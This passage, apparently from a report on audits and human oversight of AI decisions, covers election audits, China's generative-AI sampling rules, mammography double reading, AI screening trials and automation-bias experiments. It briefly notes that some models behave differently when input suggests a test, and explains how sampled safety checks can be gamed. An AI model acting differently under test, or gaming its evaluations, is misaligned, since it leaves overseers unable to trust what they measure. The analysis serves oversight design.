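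Colorado was the first state to require these audits, and the Colorado Secretary of State reports one in every election since November 2017. Officials roll dice at a public meeting to start the random selection. Boulder County's *Official results for 2026 statewide primary election posted* (2026) records that the county's audit board that July had three Republicans and three Democrats. None of the state's audits had led to a full recount, according to an undated report in The Durango Herald.

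This clean record is stronger evidence than most because, at the state's usual 3% risk limit, a wrong outcome in an audited contest has at least a 97% chance of leading to a full count. This guarantee covers only the contests that officials select. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018) explains that the first audits, in 2017, could not cover contests that crossed county lines.

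The method is harder to apply to a system that makes thousands of separate decisions. An election has one outcome, and miscounts that don't change it do little harm. When a system decides benefit claims, each wrong decision can hurt someone, and reviewing a sample of 623 claims corrects only the errors in that sample. An agency can still choose an error rate it isn't willing to accept, calculate the sample size needed to rule it out, and commit to a full review if the sample doesn't rule it out.

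### China's samples for generative AI

China has written sample sizes into its rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the country's technical committee on cybersecurity standards, sets these tests:

- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must pass.
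- Keyword lists, classifiers and similar tools check at least 10% of all training data, and at least 98% must pass.
- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. People, keyword lists and classifiers each carry out a test of this size.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a similar sample that it ought to answer.

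An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion of state power to discrimination and copyright infringement. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 and keeps most of these numbers. It specifies 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and lists the sample sizes in an appendix of reference methods. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry.

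Suppose a company's staff check 4,000 of the one billion text items in a corpus, and 160 fail. The pass rate is 96%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the staff judged every item correctly, checking 0.0004% of the corpus is enough for the company to be fairly confident that between 3.4% and 4.6% of it is bad.

But the same result means that roughly 40 million bad items remain in the corpus. The company has found 160 of them, and the rules leave the rest to filters that it must run over all the data before training.

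The sample is also weak evidence about rare dangers. If one item in 10,000 contained a particularly harmful kind of content, the corpus would hold 100,000 such items, but a sample of 4,000 would have a 67% chance of including none. If the sample did include none, the company could rule out only a rate above about 0.075%, or 750,000 items. That may not matter much for some risks, but even a few hundred items might be too many if they contained instructions that would help someone build a weapon.

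A corpus close to the threshold can pass by luck. If 4.5% of the items are bad, a sample of 4,000 has about a 7% chance of passing. A company that drew ten samples and reported only the best would have about an even chance of passing, so an inspector would need a record of every draw. Also, if staff recognise only 60% of bad items, a corpus in which 6.7% are bad will appear to have 4%.

The automated check samples 10% of the invented corpus, or 100 million items. This is far more than necessary and makes sampling error negligible, so the remaining error comes from the tools. A classifier that detects fewer than half of the bad items could report a 98% pass rate for a corpus that is 4% bad. If the company has already filtered the corpus with the same classifier, the test will find almost nothing, no matter how much the classifier missed the first time.

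The output tests have a different limitation, which is that their questions come from a bank of at least 2,000 that the company compiles. A 90% pass rate therefore applies to that bank and not to what users ask. The bank needs only 20 questions on some risks. A random 1,000 out of 2,000 would include about ten questions on any one of these risks, and a model could fail all ten and still score 99%. The 2025 standard also lists training a model on a bank of risky questions as an acceptable safety measure. If a company then tests the model on the same questions, the score will probably overstate the model's safety.

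Neither document specifies how many staff must monitor the service once it is running. The number only has to be "appropriate to the scale of the service."

### Do audits make people more careful?

The best evidence that the prospect of an audit changes behaviour comes from an experiment reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007). It covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come.

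To measure the missing money, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the quantity of materials, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimates with what each village said it had spent. The threat of a guaranteed audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from 27.7% to 19.2% according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* calls this reduction more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

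The effect is large for a fairly mild threat. Prosecutions were rare, and officials mainly risked embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom had proof of theft, which may explain why nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which Olken takes as a sign that they replaced one form of corruption with another.

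The experiment offers only limited support for small quotas because it compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty and did not test 10% or 20%. If the effect were proportional to the chance of an audit, going from 4% to 10% would reduce missing spending by only about half a percentage point. The true relationship may be quite different, especially where penalties are heavier. But with audits at 4% and little risk of prosecution, more than a quarter of the money went missing.

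### Whom an audit of an AI system could deter

The Indonesian officials knew that auditors were coming, had reputations to lose and could decide to spend the money differently. The same is true of a content moderator whose employer audits a sample of decisions every week. But an AI model in use pays no fines, and an audit alone doesn't change its parameters, so it will keep making the same kinds of mistakes. Some models may behave differently when their input suggests a test, though not because they fear a penalty, and this is a good reason to audit real cases without notice.

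Deterrence therefore has to work on the organisation responsible for the system. Its managers decide how much to spend on testing, whether to release a model with known faults and how many reviewers to hire. The Chinese rules of 2024 make individuals accountable by requiring a company that assesses its own service to have the report signed by its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal assessments. TC260 allows one person to sign in two of these roles.

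These signatures give managers something to lose if a regulator later shows that the report was false. How much they worry about that will depend on how often anyone checks. The same rules let the company assess itself or hire an outside agency, and a company that draws its own sample and judges its own results has little to fear from the sample. The Indonesian auditors, by contrast, came from a central government agency, and Olken used separate engineers to measure what the villages had built.

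Developers can use audit findings to train the model further. The 2025 standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China requires companies to deal promptly with safety problems found through monitoring and to improve the model through methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such training corrects the model after it has made mistakes, and only for the kinds of mistake that reviewers recognise. If reviewers easily spot offensive language but miss false medical claims, training on their findings may make the model more polite without making it more accurate about medicine.

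## Two radiologists for every mammogram

Public screening programmes offer mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to women without symptoms every one to three years. They find cancer in fewer than 1% of the women they screen. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as printed in July 2026, suggest that two people read every mammogram, whereas a smear laboratory can meet its quota by rechecking a tenth of its negative slides.

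*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) describes how double reading works in England. A first reader goes through a batch of about 40 women's mammograms and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. A second reader at the same centre then goes through the same batch. If both readers pass a woman, she gets a normal result. If both want to recall her, she is usually recalled. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group makes the final decision, which is called arbitration. Of the 46 centres in the study, 13 used a single third reader and 33 used a group. Of the 360 readers, 143 were radiographers with advanced training rather than radiologists.

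Some centres blind the second reader to the first reader's decision, and the software shows only that the first reader has entered one. At other centres, the second reader can see the decision.

### What the second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) used a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. For every 10,000 women, the first reader wanted to recall 476. The second reader added just over 140, making 619 in total, but arbitration cut this to 408, fewer than the first readers would have recalled alone. The centres found about 88 cancers per 10,000 women, including eight that only the second reader had spotted.

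These figures may make double reading look slightly better than it is. When arbitrators overruled a recall, the woman had no further tests, so if she did have cancer, the figures don't count it as one the first reader found.

Dutch programmes have recalled every woman whose mammogram the two readers disagreed about. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed up 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The second reader's extra recalls led to 82 more cancer diagnoses, but only 13% of the women in those extra recalls had cancer, compared with 21% of the women the first reader recalled.

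| | England, with arbitration | Netherlands, recall if either reader is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Women the first reader would recall | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Women recalled in the end | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Share of detected cancers that only the second reader spotted | 8.9% | 11.7% |

In England, second readings found one more cancer for about every 1,280 mammograms. The European Commission's 2019 evidence review for its guidelines gives an average reading time of 33 to 48 seconds, so finding each extra cancer took 12 to 17 hours of reading, not counting arbitration. The hypothetical smear laboratory needed 20 hours of rechecking to find each abnormality, and most smear abnormalities are less serious than breast cancer.

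The extra cancers were also less threatening on average. About 30% were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the other cancers. The extra invasive cancers were smaller and tended to be of lower grade. Finding a cancer while it is small may save a woman's life or spare her harsher treatment. But some small cancers would never have harmed her, and diagnosing those is known as overdiagnosis. The English data don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

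The European Commission's review pooled older studies, mostly from the days of X-ray film. Two readers found 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms than one reader did. There were also 48 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening. False alarms rose by 443, although the confidence interval for that increase includes zero. The panel split almost evenly over whether the benefits were small or moderate, and it had no estimate of the effect on deaths.

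### How independent are the two readers?

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) provides data for checking how independent two readers' misses are. At English centres where the second reader was blinded, 4,123 women had a cancer that was either found at screening or diagnosed within the next three years. The first reader correctly recalled 74% of them and the second reader 78%. If their misses were independent, both readers would have missed about 6% of the women (0.26 × 0.22), and at least one would have recalled the other 94%. After arbitration, 82% were actually recalled.

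Most of the gap is probably due to cancers that were hard or impossible to see. Some had not yet started to grow when the woman had her mammogram, so more readers would not have found them. Hiding the first reader's decision stops the second from copying it, but doesn't make a faint tumour easier to see.

Second readers do sometimes copy the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded second readers across 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, a blinded second reader agreed 69.8% of the time and an unblinded one 74.7%. When both readers agreed on recall, the woman skipped arbitration and went straight to further tests. When the first reader had passed a woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision.

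In England, letting the second reader see the first reader's decision seems to lead to more unnecessary tests but not to more missed cancers. Sensitivity was about 82% with or without blinding, while 22.1% of recalled women had cancer at blinded readings and 20.6% at unblinded ones. However, centres were not randomly assigned to blinding, and the first readers at blinded sessions also recalled fewer women, which the second reader's blinding can hardly explain. An earlier Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a large difference in sensitivity, 83% with blinding and 76% without, in a programme that recalled women whenever the readers disagreed.

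### Changing the order of the cases

If readers' attention fades as they work through a batch of mammograms, two readers who start at the same end will both be least attentive for the same women. Having one of them start from the other end would give each woman at least one fairly fresh reader. The CO-OPS trial (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea with nearly 1.2 million women. Software randomly assigned each batch to two readers working in the same order or in opposite orders.

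Reading the mammograms in opposite orders made no difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women that way and in 0.87% when they used the same order, and the rates of recall and disagreement were also nearly identical.

There was little decline to correct, because readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. The share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth case, so they raised fewer false alarms.

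This result is surprising because laboratory studies often find that attention declines. One possible reason is that a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes and the typical reader did two a day. The trial therefore can't show that attention would hold up over a full day of screening, such as reading 100 smears. Readers also recall women on fairly slight suspicion, with more than four recalls for every cancer found. They have less reason to dismiss a doubtful shadow when arbitration and further tests will correct most false alarms.

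### How many mammograms should a reader read?

Mammogram readers in England must read at least 5,000 cases a year. American federal rules require 960 over 24 months, about a tenth as many per year. The European Commission suggests between 3,500 and 11,000 a year, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

A high minimum gives readers more practice with cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that screening finds 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women in the United Kingdom and 4.2 in the United States. At those rates, readers who just met the minimum would see about 43 detectable cancers a year in England and two in the United States. A supervisor can roughly estimate a reader's sensitivity from 43 cancers, but neither the supervisor nor the reader can learn much from two.

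It is harder to show that volume itself makes readers more accurate. False alarms affect 9.3% of American women per screening round and 3.3% of British women, which is consistent with that idea. But American women are often screened every year, instead of every three years as in Britain, and usually only one reader checks each mammogram. English readers must also audit their results against their peers' and take an annual test on a standard set of cases, while their centres review interval cancers every month. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

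In the European Commission's review, double reading had more benefit where readers were less experienced, which is some indirect evidence that high-volume readers leave fewer mistakes for a colleague to catch. In some studies where both readers handled at least 5,000 mammograms a year, a second reading increased recalls and false alarms. But double reading lowered the recall rate in England, where readers have the same minimum, so how a programme settles disagreements may matter more than the exact volume.

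### Letting software choose who gets a second reader

If the second reader changes the outcome for fewer than one woman in 1,000 by finding a cancer, most second readings don't help the woman screened. Programmes could save a great deal of work if they knew in advance which ones would matter. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) found in Danish data that single reading lowered sensitivity at every level of breast density. This includes women with low density, who are obvious candidates for single reading because their mammograms are easier to read.

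The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn on the marks only after looking at the images. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists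 decided together.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which reports on cancers diagnosed after the screening. The table combines their figures with the earlier ones.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
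| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but this difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The result narrowly met the researchers' goal of showing that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

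The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the rise in sensitivity was from roughly 262/355 without AI to 338/420 with it. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Randomisation should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years under standard reading. Finding them early may have helped these women a lot, but some may have been overdiagnosed. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in-situ cancer.

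The trial removed the second reader for most women, but it also gave the remaining radiologist a risk score and, for higher-risk women, marks on the image. The results therefore support these changes in combination. They don't show that a single radiologist without this help would be safe for low-risk women.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score to make use of the low-prevalence effect. They hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on examinations they knew were low-risk and look harder at those they knew were high-risk. But a low score on a real cancer could also make a radiologist less suspicious, and wrong AI suggestions have misled radiologists in experiments. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be subtle on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the standard group, though this difference could easily be due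 to chance.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest-risk category, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms, so they did not simply obey the software.

### How well the score has to work

Under the targeted rule, second readers in MASAI saw about 7% of the examinations. The share of their usual contribution that this preserves depends on how many of the first reader's misses have a score of 10. Norwegian data in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) give a rough idea of the range. The software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers.

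In England, second readers find about 78 extra cancers per 100,000 women. If the AI scored those cancers as highly as the Norwegian screen-detected ones, a second reading of only the mammograms in the top category would find 68 of them, with a tenth of the work or less. If it scored them more like interval cancers, the second reading would find 35. The true number is probably in between, because one trained reader missed these cancers and another saw them. This rough estimate leaves out the AI's help to the first reader, which may be why MASAI did better than the estimate suggests.

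A newer version of the same software gave the top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers. That is an improvement, but it shows that a software update can change which women get a second reader while the written rule stays the same. The score also varies with local conditions. The suppliers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of the examinations in each category, yet only 7.2% of the women in MASAI received a 10.

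*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 British study, reports the same problem with Google's mammography AI. The researchers first tested the system on 115,973 old mammograms. It identified 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, at a slightly lower specificity. These percentages are lower than those in other studies, probably because the researchers counted cancers that were found up to 39 months later. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, its scores had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold.

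### Evidence from other programmes

The largest study of AI in routine screening is Germany's PRAIM, with 463,094 women at 12 sites, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. This resembles the MASAI result, but PRAIM's radiologists chose whether to use the AI. They may have used it for different kinds of cases, or the ones who liked it may have already been better readers. PRAIM is therefore good evidence that AI can work in ordinary clinics on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

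Another option is to keep the AI's opinion separate from the radiologists'. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. Any case the AI scored above a set risk level went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three opinions together did better than the usual two. Hernström and colleagues report that in the same kind of study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists, much less than the 29% increase in MASAI. They suggest that the different software, or showing radiologists the AI's information while they read, could explain the gap.

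Official advice differs. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that new Italian guidelines from ten scientific societies call for AI to decide which mammograms get one reader and which get two. The European Commission suggests not replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI, and prefers two readers with AI support, but it rates the evidence for both suggestions as very low in certainty. MASAI's design falls between the two options the Commission compared, because it kept two readers for the women at highest risk.

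### What makes a second opinion effective

If the two readers disagree, the case automatically goes to someone else for arbitration. The second reader's objection therefore has an effect even without authority over the first reader, and nobody has to confront a colleague or explain the delay to a manager. This should produce a high correction rate, at least up to the point of arbitration.

The second reader also looks at the same images as the first and can judge them independently. Many reviewers of AI decisions see the AI's answer first, like a second reader who knows the first reader's verdict. An operator could instead ask the reviewer to decide before seeing the AI's decision, and send disagreements to a third person. This would take more staff time than in mammography, where a reading takes less than a minute. For the invented system that makes 100,000 decisions a day, two five-minute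 human reviews of every decision would require nearly 2,800 people. Reviewing only a risk-based selection twice would require fewer, provided that the risk score can identify the errors.

Screening programmes can also find out later whether their readers were right. A woman with a missed cancer will often develop symptoms and see a doctor, and a cancer registry can connect her diagnosis to the earlier mammogram. Few other decisions have such a reliable way of exposing mistakes. An employer whose software rejects a good applicant will probably never hear how well she did elsewhere. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may appeal, but people who appeal aren't a random sample of those with a good case.

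Even with a registry, the evidence took a long time to collect. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to compare interval cancers with useful precision, and its final results came more than three years after the last woman enrolled. It also tested one AI product on images from one manufacturer's machines, in a country with low recall rates, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* warned that conditions like these could limit how far the results apply elsewhere. By the time the results appeared, a newer version of the software was available. An operator that updates its AI model every few months would have to judge each version on evidence that is quicker to collect but weaker, such as seeded tests or a second review of a random sample.

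## Experiments on people who check AI recommendations

Most people who oversee an AI system see its answer before they judge the case. Researchers have tested how many wrong answers people catch by giving them advice that contains known errors.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

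| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is an estimate that weights the other two by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and they departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions without looking at the mammograms would have been right 70% of the time, better than the two less experienced groups and about as good as the most experienced one.

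A check improves decisions only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce:

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of correct answers spoiled

With these figures, very experienced radiologists would improve on a system only if it was wrong more than 28% of the time, and inexperienced ones would need a system that was wrong about half the time. The condition becomes harder to meet as the system becomes more accurate. In the invented system with a 1% error rate, reviewers who correct 60% of the errors they see would do more harm than good if they also changed more than about 0.6% of the correct decisions, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

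The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in some ways. Some of the "spoiled" ratings may have been only one step away on the scale, with no effect on the patient. The figures also don't show how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the results can't be applied directly to practice. A hospital would be unlikely to keep using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

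In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times when they saw the false alarm. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This suggests that experience can protect people from some kinds of wrong advice, although the differences between groups are uncertain with so few readers.

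Evidence from real use is less tidy but consistent with this. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations entered the final medical record. Clinicians therefore kept out at most 42%, close to the 45.5% for the most experienced mammogram readers.

### Advice that people mostly ignored

Oversight can fail in ways other than automation bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair"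 version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from the fair version and a third had advice from the generic one. The researchers paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

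The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice every time. Still, the advice influenced them enough to change who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men.

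These professionals rejected a great deal of useful advice from the machine. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good. The professionals still adopted the machine's bias against women, so the rate of disagreement is a poor test of oversight.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override an AI. They also lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment had low stakes, and participants made decisions with AI advice instead of reviewing decisions the AI had already made. People may defer more when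 overruling the AI takes extra work.

### Looking for errors that hardly ever occur

In the mammogram experiment, nearly one suggestion in three was wrong, whereas reviewers of a good AI system may see one error in a hundred cases or fewer. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. The classic demonstration is a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

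Radiologists also missed more real cancers when cancer was rare in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The study added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in other ways too, but a lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists did worse when they believed they were looking at real patients.

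Errors can be much rarer than 1%. In a game about spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets become rare, people can still tell them from other items about as well as before, but they require more evidence before reporting one. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. The size of the effect is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and few studies tested target rates below 1%.

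This caution is partly sensible. When nearly every case is fine, a doubtful sign is probably nothing, and the formula above shows how quickly false objections can outweigh real corrections. But a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, so a reviewer who tries only to be right as often as possible will object too rarely.

Methods that help people catch rare errors can also cause more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven experiments in which Wolfe's group tried methods such as making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one method helped people find more of the rare targets. It gave them short bursts of cases with many targets and told them whether each answer was right, but it also caused more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in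 which exaggerating how many cancers people had missed made them too ready to report cancer. An employer could hardly lie to its reviewers like this for long, but it can make errors more common by adding test cases with known errors.

Feedback can also backfire. In the pooled studies, the shift was larger when people learned the correct answer after every case. If 99 cases in 100 are fine, a reviewer mostly learns from such feedback that there was nothing to find. All of these experiments involve searching images, so it is only a reasonable guess that people react similarly to rare errors in loan files or benefit claims.

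### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three kinds rely on people to oversee algorithms, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably.

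An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one. Staff with discretion can override the system's recommendations, but they often do so in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States, for instance, have overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and these overrides were often harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Policies on meaningful oversight usually call for reviewers to understand the system and weigh its advice against everything else they know. However, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training.

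Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a machine as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Green thinks agencies should worry about frequent disagreement instead. If a system is so poor that staff must keep overruling it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The second part of the argument is that these rules do harm, because a promise of human review makes a bad system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology's vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system, and the chief admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

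Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before they adopt it. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision suits automation, since some decisions depend too much on individual judgment. If people will oversee the system, the agency would then test whether they can, first in cheap experiments with laypeople and then with the practitioners who would use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. The agency would keep monitoring afterwards because behaviour changes. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool and then gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

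The argument that an unproven safeguard shouldn't justify a risky system is hard to dispute. Green's default is more debatable, because in most cases where evidence of a benefit is missing, Green would leave the decision to people alone, who can also do badly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against someone who didn't respond to the claim. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them and awarded less money in 10%. Its attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. If an agency waits years for perfect evidence about an AI tool, mistakes like these continue in the meantime.

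### What reviewers can add

Green acknowledges contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores the risk in reports of child neglect and abuse. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. One likely reason is that staff hear details from the caller that the score leaves out. A radiologist looking at the same image as the AI doesn't have this advantage. People should therefore oversee a system best when they have information it lacks, and rules that only count reviews don't require them to have any.

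A tool can also help reviewers by making its answers easy to check. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that marks whether the debt files meet each legal requirement and highlights the passage that supports its answer. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. On requirements that involved a lot of searching, the assistant cut errors by up to 62%. The researchers think the test probably understates the benefit because the students had more time than court staff do, but court staff in a hurry might also skip the highlighted passages.

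This seems to conflict with the finding that explanations make people trust bad advice. The results probably differ because of what the explanations contain. A fluent account of why the AI reached its answer can persuade people even if the answer is wrong, whereas a highlighted line in a bank statement lets them check for themselves. Highlighting helps less if the AI has overlooked a document, because nothing in that document will be highlighted.

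Access to a good model doesn't by itself ensure that doctors reason better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4, now an old model, didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although it did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. Other work suggests larger gains when doctors are trained in AI or follow a set procedure for working with it.

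Sending only the doubtful cases to people doesn't solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. This selection did find many errors, since the AI had got 76 of the questions wrong. But seeing the AI's answers helped people only on the questions it had got right and made no meaningful difference on the others, where people adopted a wrong answer more often than not. This pattern did not appear when the researchers instead gave people smaller parts of a question and hid the AI's answers.

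### Judging before seeing the advice

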